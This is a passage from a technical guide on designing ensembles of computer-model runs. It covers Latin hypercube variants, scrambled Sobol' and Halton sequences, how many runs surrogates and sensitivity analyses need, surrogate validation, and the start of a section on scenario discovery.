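Ordinary optimized designs have a fixed number of runs, but a project may receive its computing time in stages. Several kinds of Latin hypercube contain smaller ones. A nested design has one small Latin hypercube inside a large one, which is useful when a slow, detailed model and a fast, coarse version share inputs. A sliced design consists entirely of smaller Latin hypercubes that an algorithm optimizes together.

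Williamson's k-extended Latin hypercube instead grows one batch at a time, until k batches of n runs form a single Latin hypercube of kn runs:

1. Build an optimized Latin hypercube of n runs.
2. Choose the slices for another n runs by simulated annealing, scoring the old and new runs together on a weighted sum of ρ² and a rescaled φ_p.
3. Divide each of the n slices of every input into k thinner ones.
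4. Put each new run in thin slices that no earlier run has used.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are k batches.

Step 4 always succeeds. Each batch uses one thin slice within every original slice, so some remain free until the last batch fills them.

In a test with five batches of eight runs, a sliced design had much better spacing than a k-extended design once all 40 runs were complete (a φ₅₀ of 6.8 compared with 19.1). The k-extended design had better spacing after the first and second batches and lower correlations throughout, so it is the safer choice when a deadline or a supercomputer queue might cut the experiment short.

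Williamson used the method for NEMO, an ocean model that took about 7.5 hours to simulate 30 years. The ensemble had 400 runs in 25 batches of 16 and varied 20 continuous inputs and one switch. The team set aside one batch to test later how sensitive the model was to its starting conditions. Seven extra versions of each of the 16 runs in that batch would bring the total to 512, the most the team could run without doubling the processors it reserved.

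Williamson also used the batches to check the surrogate, leaving out one batch at a time, refitting the surrogate to the other 384 runs and predicting the missing 16. Of the 400 outcomes, 18 fell outside their 95 percent intervals, close to the expected 20. But one batch had more than three misses, and three of them were in the same corner of the input space. Other batches showed a similar pattern, which leaving out single runs had not revealed.

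Later batches can also concentrate on the inputs that affect the output. *A sequential maximum projection design framework for computer experiments with inert factors* (Ba, Myers and Wang, 2018) screens out inputs with no effect as the design grows, so that the final runs fill the space of the remaining inputs.

### Choosing a criterion

| Use | Suitable design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a surrogate | MaxPro Latin hypercube | Keeps runs apart in every projection when the important inputs are unknown |
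| Estimating averages or shares | Low centered discrepancy, or uMaxPro | Covers the box evenly and avoids MaxPro's bias |
| Scenario discovery | Orthogonal-array-based, or low centered discrepancy | Covers combinations of two inputs, including their corners |
| Runs that arrive in batches | k-extended or sliced Latin hypercube | Makes each batch usable on its own |

The advice on scenario discovery is an inference from the fact that limits on two or three inputs usually define the regions of interest. The comparisons measured spacing, averages and surrogate errors, but not success in finding such regions.

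The choice matters most when runs are scarce. A random Latin hypercube of 1,000 runs puts 40 of them, give or take 5, in the corner where k and σ are both in their lowest fifths. For a model as fast as the SIE model, adding runs is easier than optimizing their positions.

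## Low-discrepancy sequences and models with many inputs

An optimized Latin hypercube requires a computer search, and the analyst usually has to fix the number of runs beforehand. A low-discrepancy sequence avoids both requirements. A formula generates its points one after another, so the analyst can keep adding runs for as long as the computing budget lasts. New points fill the gaps between earlier ones, which stay where they are. Averaging a model's outcome over these points is called quasi-Monte Carlo because they replace the random draws of ordinary Monte Carlo.

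### Star discrepancy

Discrepancy measures how unevenly a design fills the input space. With every input scaled to run from 0 to 1, consider a box with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at a point a. In a perfectly even design, the share of points inside the box would equal its volume. The star discrepancy is the largest difference between the two over all such boxes:

D*_N = max over a of |(points in the box)/N − a₁ × a₂ × … × a_d|

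The Koksma–Hlawka inequality connects this number to the error of an average:

|average over the runs − true average| ≤ D*_N × V(f)

Here V(f) is the Hardy–Krause variation of the outcome f. With one input, it is the sum of all the rises and falls of f across the input's range. The error is therefore at most the product of two factors, one that depends on the design and one that depends on the model.

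The inequality shows why low discrepancy is desirable, but it rarely gives a usable error estimate. Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, notes that V(f) is usually much harder to compute than the average. For a yes-or-no outcome with two or more inputs, V(f) is generally infinite unless the edges of the region where the outcome is yes run parallel to the axes. The outcome of the SIE model's efficiency condition changes along the line g_ν = g_R, which crosses the box at an angle, so the inequality sets no limit on the error in the share of runs that meet the condition.

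### Reversing the digits

The simplest low-discrepancy sequence covers one input and dates from a 1935 paper by van der Corput. Runs are numbered from zero, and each run's value is its number in binary with the digits reversed and placed after the binary point.

| Run | In binary | Reversed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 0.100 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 010 | 0.010 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 011 | 0.110 | 3/4 |
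| 4 | 100 | 0.001 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 | 3/8 |
| 7 | 111 | 0.111 | 7/8 |

Even-numbered runs fall in the lower half of the range and odd-numbered runs in the upper half. Of any four consecutive runs, one falls in each quarter of the range, and of any eight, one falls in each eighth. The star discrepancy of these eight points is 0.125, compared with an average of about 0.29 for eight random points.

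The function f(x) = x has a variation of 1, so the inequality allows an error of at most 0.125. The eight points average 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the true average of 0.5.

### Several inputs

Halton's 1960 sequence gives each input its own number base, usually the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, because all the points would lie on a diagonal if every input used the same reversed digits. Run 5 is written as 12 in base 3, which reverses to 0.21, or 7/9. For the first two inputs, any 72 consecutive points include exactly one in each cell of an 8 × 9 grid.

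Larger bases need more points to fill the space. The tenth and eleventh inputs use bases 29 and 31, so the first 29 points have the values i/29 and i/31 and lie on a straight line. Owen shows that even 100 points cover this pair poorly, though rearranging the digits helps.

The sequence Sobol' published in 1967 uses base 2 for every input. Each input has its own list of binary fractions, called direction numbers, which a program derives from polynomials and a few starting values. *A Scrambled Method of Moments* (2019) notes that different starting values give different Sobol' sequences, which can perform differently in finite samples.

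To find an input's value for a run, the program picks the direction numbers that match the 1s in the run's binary number, counting from the right. It combines them digit by digit, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1. The first input's direction numbers are the binary fractions 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which reproduce the van der Corput sequence. The second input's list starts 0.1, 0.11, 0.101. Run 6 is 110 in binary, so it uses the second and third numbers in each list, which combine to 0.011, or 0.375 in decimal, for both inputs.

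The first eight points are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25), (0.125, 0.625), (0.625, 0.125), (0.375, 0.375) and (0.875, 0.875). If the square is divided into eight equal boxes, whether as eight columns, eight rows, a 4 × 2 grid or a 2 × 4 grid, each box contains exactly one point. A Latin hypercube of eight runs guarantees this only for the rows and columns.

A (t, m, s)-net in base 2 generalizes this property. It is a set of 2^m points for s inputs. Every box of volume 2^t/2^m that can be made by repeatedly halving the input ranges contains exactly 2^t of these points. A smaller t means that the points are spread evenly across smaller boxes. The eight points above have t = 0.

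The value of t grows with the number of inputs. The general guarantee for Sobol' points with six inputs has t = 8, so 1,024 points are certain to balance only boxes that cover at least a quarter of the space. The guarantees for single inputs and pairs of inputs are much stronger.

### Scrambling

The plain Sobol' sequence is deterministic, so the analyst cannot estimate its error by repeating the experiment. Scrambling, which Owen introduced in 1995, makes this possible by adding randomness without spoiling the balance. For each input:

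1. Flip a coin, and on heads exchange the lower and upper halves of the range, along with the points in them.
2. Within each half, flip a separate coin to decide whether to exchange its two quarters.
3. Continue with eighths, sixteenths and so on.

The exchanges move whole boxes, so the points remain a net. Each point on its own is equally likely to land anywhere, so the average is unbiased. Repeating the process with new coin flips gives independent estimates, whose spread gives a standard error.

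Owen suggests ten repetitions as a default. He reports a study by L'Ecuyer and colleagues that tested ordinary Student's t confidence intervals for five randomized designs as part of 2,400 comparisons. The intervals fell short of their stated coverage in only three cases, all with five repetitions.

Scrambling can also improve accuracy. For a smooth enough model, the typical error with scrambled points falls almost in proportion to N^(−3/2), compared with about N^(−1) for plain Sobol' points and N^(−1/2) for random draws. Quadrupling the runs divides the error by about eight with scrambled points, four with plain Sobol' points and two with random draws.

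The variance of a scrambled average also can't exceed a fixed multiple of the variance from random sampling, but that multiple can be large when there are many inputs. *Coarse scrambling for Sobol' and Niederreiter sequences* (2025) includes a 37-input function built to expose this weakness and proposes a form of scrambling whose multiple grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

### Three rules for using the points

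**A power of two is a good choice for the number of runs.** The first four van der Corput points average 0.375, which is 0.125 below the true mean of 0.5. Adding a fifth point lowers the average to 0.325, which increases the error. The estimate doesn't improve on the four-point average until the eighth point.

The same problem affects larger designs. Owen warns that 1,000 Sobol' points can be less accurate than 512. Roy (2026), in *LAT*, compared the errors at 1,000 and 1,024 points for several test functions. Stopping at 1,000 tripled the error for one function with five inputs and raised it nearly eightfold for another.

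The first point of an unscrambled Sobol' sequence is zero for every input. Many programs skip it because converting zero to a normally distributed value gives minus infinity, but it is worth keeping. Owen (2020), in *On dropping the first Sobol' point*, shows that with 16 points and two inputs, replacing the first point with the 17th leaves one cell of the 4 × 4 grid empty and puts two points in another.

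The replacement also changes the average by (f(x_(N+1)) − f(x₁))/N, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, while the error of a scrambled design can shrink almost as fast as N^(−3/2). Owen confirmed both rates on a simple sum of exponentials with 32 to 16,384 points. At those rates, the ratio of the error without the first point to the error with it grows about 23-fold over that range. Scrambling is a better remedy because it moves the first point away from the corner.

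When the result is a share of runs, replacing one run out of 1,024 can change it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Thinning a low-discrepancy sequence is a mistake because it can leave half of an input's range unsampled. For example, taking every second van der Corput point leaves 0, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.375, which are all in the lower half. Suppose the first column of a Sobol' design for the SIE model sets g_ν, which ranges from 0.42 to 2.02 on a linear axis. Every second run then has g_ν below 1.22. The efficiency condition holds in 41 percent of that half of the input space and in all of the other half, so the thinned runs would understate the correct overall share of 70 percent. Scrambling can change which half the thinned runs cover, but they would still miss the other half.

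The same thing can happen by accident if an analyst assigns alternate runs to two computers and one fails. Owen describes a safer way to divide the work. The analyst generates one more column than the model needs and uses it to assign the runs, for example by sending those with values below 0.5 to the first computer. Each computer then has its own low-discrepancy design.

### How Sobol' points compare with a Latin hypercube

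A Latin hypercube removes the additive part of the variance, but the error from interactions still falls only as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of runs. Scrambled Sobol' points also reduce the error from interactions within small groups of inputs. Roy tested a three-input function consisting entirely of a three-way interaction. The typical error was 0.0040 with 1,000 random draws, 0.0039 with a 1,000-run Latin hypercube, and 0.00016 with 1,024 Sobol' points.

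For an additive function with five inputs, the Latin hypercube was slightly more accurate than 1,024 Sobol' points and 11 times more accurate than 1,000.

The advantage of Sobol' points shrinks for yes-or-no outcomes. For any N, Roy's own design, LAT, divides the box into N cells of equal volume and puts one point in each. It was much less accurate than Sobol' points on smooth functions with interactions, but when the outcome jumped from 0 to 1 across a tilted plane, the two designs' errors differed by less than 35 percent.

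Sobol' points should still do well on the efficiency condition, because it depends on only two inputs. With the two growth rates in the first two columns, 1,024 Sobol' points put exactly one run in each cell of a 32 × 32 grid. Only the roughly 42 cells that the boundary crosses contribute error. If the points in those cells were independent, the standard error of the share would be about 0.23 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 for a Latin hypercube and 1.4 for random draws.

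Dividing the ranges of two inputs into quarters gives 16 cells. In a design with six inputs, 1,024 Sobol' points put exactly 64 runs in each cell for every pair of inputs. A random Latin hypercube of the same size puts 64 runs in each cell on average, with a standard deviation of 6.

With dozens of inputs, how evenly the points cover each pair of inputs depends on the direction numbers. According to *Comparison of Sobol' sequences in financial applications* (2018), Joe and Kuo found that their 2003 set covered some pairs very unevenly, and they published better numbers in 2008. Owen recommends the 2008 set.

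**Adding runs.** The second 512 points of a Sobol' sequence combine with the first 512 to form a net of 1,024. An analyst can therefore double an ensemble without discarding any runs, as long as the program continues the same scrambled sequence. But each good size is twice the last. Halton points are less accurate in most tests, but their accuracy depends less on stopping at particular sizes, so they suit projects that may stop at any time.

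The fast rates appear only once an ensemble has enough runs. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Radiative Transfer* (2024) cites a result by Morokoff and Caflisch that the error at first falls as N^(−1/2), as with random draws. The number of runs needed to reach the faster rate grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) compared starting designs for an optimization problem with four inputs. Latin hypercubes and Sobol' points performed about equally well, and both saved between 1.4 and 2 rounds of the search compared with random starts.

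### Why the standard bound is no guide

Textbooks usually state that the error of a low-discrepancy sequence with N runs and d inputs is at most proportional to (log N)^d/N. With enough runs, this bound is smaller than the N^(−1/2) error of random sampling, but for models with many inputs the number of runs required is impractically large.

| Inputs | (log N)^d/N at 1,000 runs | Runs needed to bring it below 1 |
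|---|---|---|
| 6 | 109 | 24 million |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹³ | 10³⁹ |
| 30 | 1.5 × 10²² | 10⁶⁵ |

The star discrepancy can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. The figures also omit the constant in front of the bound, which is unknown. Owen and Pan (2021), in *Where are the logs?*, note that such bounds led the developers of one program to limit it to 12 inputs. *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) describes a long-held belief that quasi-Monte Carlo was unsuitable for more than about ten inputs.

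The bound is so pessimistic partly because it allows the worst-case function to change with N, whereas an analyst keeps the same model as the runs increase. Owen and Pan proved that some fixed functions do need several powers of log N when there are many inputs, but their proof doesn't produce an example. They searched for one by exploiting known weaknesses of the sequences, and could not show that any function they tried needs more than the first power with Sobol' points.

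### Effective dimension

In 1995 Paskov and Traub reported great success with low-discrepancy points on financial valuation problems with 360 inputs. To explain it, Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen divided the variance of a similar function into parts due to single inputs, pairs, triples and larger groups. They defined effective dimension in two ways:

- In the superposition sense, it is the smallest r for which groups of at most r inputs account for 99 percent of the variance.
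- In the truncation sense, it is the smallest r for which the first r inputs, alone and in combination, account for 99 percent.

Inputs acting individually accounted for about 99.96 percent of the variance in their function, so its effective dimension was 1 in the superposition sense. Many inputs may still have mattered. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) reports Paskov's estimates of effective dimension for ten parts of a mortgage security, which ranged from 42 to 338 under a form of the truncation definition.

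Low effective dimension helps Sobol' points because single inputs and small groups of inputs then account for almost all of the variance. The points cover single inputs and most small groups evenly, so these contribute little error. They cover large groups poorly, but this adds little error because large groups account for almost none of the variance.

Large groups of inputs would need a huge number of runs. Owen points out that a net guarantees nothing useful about a group of inputs until it has at least 2^(t+1) points. For the first ten inputs together, the general value of t is 23, so the net would need about 17 million points.

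Some Sobol' sequences have Property A, which means that for d inputs, 2^d points put one run in each cell formed by halving every input's range. This takes 64 runs for six inputs but over a billion for 30. *Implementation of irreducible Sobol sequences in prime power bases* (2019) describes the property as somewhat meaningless when it requires far more runs than anyone would do.

The mean dimension is related to the effective dimension but easier to compute. The analyst picks a random point, redraws each input in turn while holding the others fixed, and adds up half the squared changes in the outcome. The mean dimension is the average of this sum over many starting points, divided by the outcome's variance. It equals 1 for an additive model and 1.13 for the function 30 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 16x₁x₂. In the SIE model, interactions account for about 39 percent of the variance, so the mean dimension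 is at least about 1.39.

### Head-to-head tests

In *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*, Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2015) compared random draws, unoptimized Latin hypercubes and Sobol' points on functions with known averages. They used up to about a million points and repeated each test 50 times. For each method, they fitted the error to a curve proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of points, so a larger α means the error falls faster as points are added.

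| Type of function | Inputs | α, random | α, Latin hypercube | α, Sobol' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few inputs dominate | 360 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| A few inputs dominate | 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| All inputs matter, weak interactions | 30 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| All inputs matter, weak interactions | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| All inputs matter, strong interactions | 10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

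For the 360-input function, a single Sobol' sequence came close to the true average after about 16 points, while random draws and Latin hypercubes needed about 500. Latin hypercubes clearly improved on random draws only for functions with weak interactions. For those with 30 inputs, they also performed about as well as Sobol' points up to about 1,000 runs.

Kucherenko and colleagues argue that this type of function is rare in practice because a few inputs usually dominate, and they call Sobol' points the safest choice for an unknown function. They left optimized Latin hypercubes out of their comparison because searching for a large optimized design takes too long, so the comparison doesn't show whether Sobol' points are safer than those designs.

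More recent tests use engineering models. Roy ran each method 200 times on five of them and divided the variance of random draws by the variance of the method. A ratio of 100 means the method's error is a tenth of that from random draws.

| Model | Inputs | Latin hypercube, 1,000 runs | Sobol', 1,000 runs | Sobol', 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow through a borehole | 8 | 31 | 1,300 | 41,000 |
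| Electronic circuit | 6 | 160 | 3,700 | 820,000 |
| Piston | 7 | 20 | 710 | 6,400 |
| Aircraft wing weight | 10 | 84 | 2,200 | 58,000 |
| Robot arm | 8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Sobol' points did much better than the Latin hypercube on the first four models, even when the sequence was cut off at 1,000 points. No method gained much on the robot arm, whose outcome depends on all its inputs jointly. Owen tested the same five functions with ten scrambled sets of points. His variance ratio for the robot arm was only 3.4 with 1,024 points per set but rose to 585 with 524,288, so the benefit may require too many runs for a model that is slow to run.

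These functions are favorable cases because they are smooth, have at most ten inputs and follow fairly simple formulas, as Owen acknowledges. A growth model whose outcome is whether a threshold was crossed should show much smaller gains.

### Where random draws do as well

With many inputs, random draws are nearly as good as Sobol' points at leaving no part of the input space far from a run. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) measured how much of the space lies within a given distance of the nearest design point. Sobol' points had a slight advantage with few inputs but were almost equivalent to random ones in higher dimensions, in tests that included 1,024 points with 10 and 20 inputs. Similarly, Roy found that with 30 inputs, random draws, Latin hypercubes, Halton points, Sobol' points and LAT agreed to within 0.05 percent on one measure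 of discrepancy. An analyst searching for a small region defined by many inputs therefore gains little from the choice of design.

Strong interactions among many inputs also remove most of the advantage. Discarding many runs afterward does too, because the surviving points may no longer form a net. If a model is fast enough, precision is not a concern. With Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws of the SIE model, the standard error of the SIE share is only about 0.1 percentage points.

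Even in these cases, Owen finds that scrambled points seldom do worse than random ones. The main cost is some extra programming.

### Choosing for 6, 10 or 30 inputs

| Inputs | Up to a few hundred runs | About 1,000 runs or more |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Latin hypercube based on an orthogonal array, or with low centered discrepancy | Scrambled Sobol' points |
| About 10 | Latin hypercube with low centered discrepancy | Scrambled Sobol' points, with the inputs most likely to matter in the first columns |
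| About 30 | Latin hypercube, unless a few inputs probably dominate | Either at about 1,000 runs; scrambled Sobol' points from 2,048 |

The evidence for the right-hand column is stronger for 6 and 10 inputs than for 30. The advice for small ensembles is partly judgment, because few tests have compared optimized Latin hypercubes with Sobol' points at those sizes. If the budget allows 1,000 runs but not 1,024, a Latin hypercube is better for a nearly additive model, but Sobol' points are usually better when interactions matter.

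When a model has about 30 inputs, like the 33-input AI Futures Model, the analyst can also use the first ensemble to find the inputs that matter. A second design can then vary only those inputs, as long as the analyst chooses them by their total-order indices. For the SIE model, 1,024 scrambled Sobol' points with g_ν and g_R in the first two columns are a sensible start, and the analyst can double the number of points if the results are still unclear.

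## How many runs are enough

The number of runs an analyst needs depends on what the ensemble is for. One use is to estimate the share of runs with some outcome, such as an SIE. With N random draws, the standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true share. Estimating a share near 50 percent to within 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,070 random draws, regardless of how many inputs the model has. A space-filling design usually needs fewer. Fitting a surrogate, ranking the inputs and finding a small region each require a different calculation.

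### Ten runs per input for a surrogate

The best-known rule recommends ten runs per input for fitting a surrogate (a fast approximation of a slow model), or 60 for the SIE model. Researchers had used it since the 1990s with little justification when Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, tested it on random smooth functions. In these functions, the outcomes at two points x and x′ have the correlation

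exp(−Σⱼ θⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger θⱼ means that the outcome changes faster along input j. If θⱼ is 10, two points half a range apart in that input alone have a correlation of only 0.08. The sum of all the θⱼ, the total sensitivity, is the main measure of how hard a function is to predict.

The team used functions with 5, 10, 15 and 20 inputs and drew 50 for each setting. They fitted a Gaussian process to between 7 and 20 runs per input and predicted each run from all the others. Their target was a typical (root-mean-square) error below 10 percent of the range of outcomes. On average, ten runs per input met this target when the total sensitivity was 10 or less, but barely met it or missed it when the total was 20 or more. Functions with a higher total sensitivity were still manageable if a few inputs accounted for most of it.

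Doubling the runs roughly halved the error for easy functions, where it was already small, but a hard function with 15 inputs needed about eight times as many runs for the same improvement. Loeppky and colleagues therefore recommend ten runs per input as a first experiment. If the surrogate still predicts badly, a moderate number of extra runs probably won't fix it, and the analyst may have to narrow the input ranges or reformulate the problem.

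The rule of ten runs per input assumes a smooth outcome. Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, calculated that a rougher function with four inputs needs at least 112 runs, not 40, to reduce the typical error to 5 percent of the outcome's standard deviation. For functions of this kind, halving the distance over which outcomes stay correlated multiplied the required runs by about eight. They also note that with 20 inputs, 200 runs are too few even to fit a linear model with all main effects and two-way interactions, which has 211 coefficients. Ten runs per input can work there only if many inputs have no effect or do not interact with the others.

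### Hundreds or thousands per input for sensitivity analysis

Regional sensitivity analysis splits the runs into those with the outcome of interest and those without, then compares how each input is distributed in the two groups. Moallemi and colleagues report rules of thumb from a 2016 review by Pianosi, Beven and colleagues, *Sensitivity analysis of environmental models*. These are roughly 100 to 1,000 runs per input for regional analysis and about 1,000 or more per input for variance-based methods such as Sobol' indices. With six inputs, that means roughly 600 to 6,000 runs for regional analysis and about 6,000 or more for variance-based methods.

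Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, measured how many runs three river models needed. They resampled each ensemble 1,000 times and compared the results. They counted a ranking as stable when the most influential inputs moved by less than one place, on average, in 95 percent of comparisons, and an index as stable when its 95 percent confidence interval was narrower than 0.05.

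| Result that had to be stable | 5 inputs | 13 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, regional analysis | 500 | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| Ranking, total-order Sobol' indices | 3,500 | 112,500 | 130,000 |
| Values of Sobol' indices | 350,000 | 450,000 | More than 520,000 |

The regional rankings took 100 to 540 runs per input, within the rule of thumb. The Sobol' ranking for the 13-input model took almost 8,700 runs per input, far more than the 1,000 an analyst might plan for. Sarrazin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of inputs and the number of runs needed, partly because inputs of nearly equal importance keep switching ranks, even when there are few inputs. They advise against using a single rule for every model.

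An analyst who only wants to discard unimportant inputs can use the elementary effects test, which takes fewer runs. It changes one input at a time but starts from many points spread over the whole input space. The test took 560 runs for the 13-input model and 5,100 for the 50-input one, while estimating total-order indices took more than 200,000 for each. For the 13-input model, both methods identified the same single input as unimportant.

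### The chance of missing a region

Exploratory modelers often want to know whether an outcome occurs anywhere in the box. If it occurs in a region that takes up a fraction v of the volume, one random run misses the region with probability 1 − v, and N independent runs all miss it with probability

(1 − v)^N

If a region fills 1 percent of the box, the chance that 300 runs all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. In general, a 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 3/v runs, where v is the fraction of the box that the region fills. Sixty runs, enough for a six-input surrogate by the ten-per-input rule, would miss the 1 percent region 55 percent of the time.

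By the same formula, if none of 1,000 random runs produces some outcome, the region where it occurs probably fills less than about 0.3 percent of the box. The outcome could still be probable, because real conditions may fall in that region more often than its volume suggests.

The region of input space that produces an outcome shrinks quickly as the outcome depends on more inputs being in particular ranges. If an outcome occurs only when k inputs are all in the top half of their ranges, its region fills 2^(−k) of the input space, and each additional input doubles the number of runs needed.

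| Inputs that must be high (k) | Share of the box | Runs for a 95% chance of one hit | Runs for 50 hits on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 25% | 11 | 200 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 47 | 800 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 191 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 766 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3,067 | 51,200 |

Only the inputs that define the region where the outcome occurs affect how many runs are needed. A model with 33 inputs needs no more runs than one with six if the same two inputs cause the outcome.

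The last column is there because a single hit proves that the region exists but gives almost no information about its shape. If m runs land at random inside a box-shaped region, the run nearest each edge is on average 1/(m + 1) of the region's width away from it. That distance is half the width with one run and about 2 percent with 50. A search algorithm also needs enough hits to evaluate the boxes it proposes. If a proposed box contains 50 runs and 80 percent of them have the outcome, the standard error of that share is almost 6 percentage points. Fifty is a working figure, not an established rule, but most such results would be very uncertain with only ten.

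In the SIE model, 7 percent of Tadepalli's weighted draws meet the efficiency condition but fail the capability condition. A sample of 60 weighted draws would almost certainly include at least one of these cases, but it would include only about four, too few to show that low values of k (here the task-length index) and σ cause them. A sample of 1,024 would include about 72.

These figures assume independent random draws, but they are a reasonable guide for planning a space-filling design unless only one or two inputs define the region.

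### Checking after the runs

No rule for the number of runs applies to every model, so the analyst should test whether the results depend on it. Moallemi and colleagues describe two such tests. In convergence analysis, the analyst repeats the calculation on parts of the ensemble and checks whether the answer changes. In robustness analysis, the analyst runs a fresh design of the same size and compares the two answers.

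Kwakkel and colleagues did a quick version of the first test. They scored flood-protection plans for a fictional Dutch river using 200 runs per plan, and found that adding runs barely changed the scores of ten randomly generated plans. Elsewhere in the study they used 5,000 runs because earlier work with the same model had shown that number was enough, which is good evidence for that model but not for others.

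When a design is divided into parts, each part must itself be a good design, such as the first 512 points of a 1,024-point Sobol' sequence or a batch of a k-extended Latin hypercube. A fresh design needs a new shuffle or scrambling, because reusing the old one would give the same answer.

A result that levels off as runs are added may still be wrong, because two samples can agree by chance. Sarrazin and colleagues therefore look at confidence intervals from resampling, which requires no new runs. But resampling fails when the ensemble is very small. In their tests, some intervals grew at first as they added runs, because the smallest samples contained too little variety to reveal the uncertainty.

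Too few runs can give unreliable results. Textbook advice for the elementary effects test implied 140 runs for the 13-input river model. At that size, the 95th percentile of the differences between rankings was more than four places, so an analyst could easily have named the wrong inputs as most important. In the SIE model, a set of 60 draws would usually contain between one and eight cases where only the efficiency condition holds, so the estimated share of such cases could be 2 percent in one set and 13 percent in the next. Sets of 1,000 draws would usually give estimates between 5 and 9 percent.

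Part of a result can still be usable when the whole fails a check. In the regional analysis of the 50-input river model, two inputs had clearly higher indices than the rest, which were so close together that their order kept changing. An analyst with fewer than 25,000 runs could still have reported the top two and left the others unranked.

Scattering 100,000 random test points through the box and finding those farthest from their nearest run shows approximately where the largest gaps are. With many inputs, some distance is unavoidable. For six inputs, each with its range scaled to 1, and 1,024 runs, at least half of the box is more than 0.21 from the nearest run under any design. Checking a grid over each pair of inputs for empty cells is therefore more useful, especially after discarding runs.

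Crashed runs are worth mapping separately because they may cluster where the model behaves strangely. Loeppky and colleagues discuss an Arctic sea ice model in which 12 of the first 81 runs failed, which suggested to them that the program was erratic in parts of the input space.

### When the model is slow

At one hour per run, 3,200 runs take 133 days on a single computer, while 60 take two and a half. For a model this slow, it makes sense to fit a surrogate to the 60 runs and explore that instead. A model as fast as the SIE model doesn't need one. Surrogates work best when the outcome is smooth and few inputs interact. With 500 runs, Harari and colleagues found that a Gaussian process predicted poorly once about 15 inputs interacted, but it predicted purely additive functions well even with 26 active inputs.

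The standard test is to predict runs that the surrogate has not seen. *Space-filling Design* recommends the following procedure:

1. Build one Latin hypercube large enough for both fitting and testing, and run the model at every point.
2. Split the runs at random into a fitting set and a test set.
3. Fit the surrogate to the first set and predict the outcomes of the second.
4. Compute the typical error, and repeat with new designs if the budget allows.

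When runs are too scarce to set any aside for testing, the analyst can leave out one run at a time, as Loeppky and colleagues did. Harari and colleagues had a fast formula for the cycle time of a piston, so they could test their surrogates on 100,000 extra runs. They fitted the surrogates to five of the formula's seven inputs, omitting two that hardly matter. The table shows averages over 50 random Latin hypercubes.

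| Runs used for fitting | Typical error, relative to the outcome's standard deviation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 11% | 98.9% |
| 70 | 8% | 99.4% |
| 120 | 5% | 99.8% |

These are good results for a smooth formula, but a low typical error can hide the feature an exploratory study most needs. Suppose an outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at a regime boundary, and the surrogate replaces the jump with a straight ramp that takes up a tenth of the box. The error peaks at 0.5 in the middle of the ramp and is zero outside it. The typical error over the whole box is √(0.1/12), or about 0.09, so the surrogate meets the 10 percent target even though it shows a gradual change where the outcome jumps.

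The sea-ice model, which has 13 inputs, shows a similar pattern of errors. After 69 successful runs, the typical error was below 10 percent of the range for all four outcomes, but the largest errors for two of them were 47 and 56 percent. With 157 runs, they were still 45 and 49 percent. An analyst should therefore report the largest error as well as the typical one, and plot where the large errors occur. If they lie along a surface, the surrogate has probably blurred a boundary. If they lie in one corner, as in Williamson's ocean ensemble, the surrogate may be unreliable only there.

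A second test is to count the held-out runs that the surrogate puts in the wrong regime. Most runs are far from the boundary and easy to classify, so the count should cover only those whose predicted outcome is close to the threshold. If too few held-out runs are that close, the analyst can run the real model at a few points on each side of the predicted boundary.

It is often possible to avoid the problem by fitting a continuous quantity instead of the yes-or-no outcome. In the SIE model, the logarithms of the two returns are sums of simple functions of one input each:

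ln r_E = ln g_ν − ln g_R

ln r_C = ln k + ln s + ln g_h − ln(1 − σ) − ln g_R

Surrogates for these two quantities can be fitted from few runs, and the boundary is where the lower of the two equals zero. Each quantity needs its own surrogate, because the lower of the two has a kink where they cross. If a model has no such quantity, one can fit separate surrogates on the two sides of the jump, provided each side has enough runs.

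A surrogate cannot make up for a region that the original runs missed. Even if an analyst evaluates the surrogate 100,000 times, N in (1 − v)^N is still 60, the number of runs of the real model.

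## Finding the input regions behind an outcome with PRIM and CART

When an ensemble has a thousand runs and six inputs, nobody can tell by reading the table which inputs led to an outcome. Scenario discovery is a computer search of this table for simple input regions in which an outcome of interest is concentrated. Researchers at RAND developed it in the early 2000s. It has four steps:

1. Label each run 1 if it has the outcome of interest and 0 if it does not.
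2. Run an algorithm that proposes regions with many 1s and few 0s. These are usually boxes, which put limits on a few of the inputs.
3. Check that the limits are not accidents of the particular runs.
4. Give the region a name that people can use in discussion.

The named region is the scenario, which here means a set of futures with something in common rather than a single story about the future.

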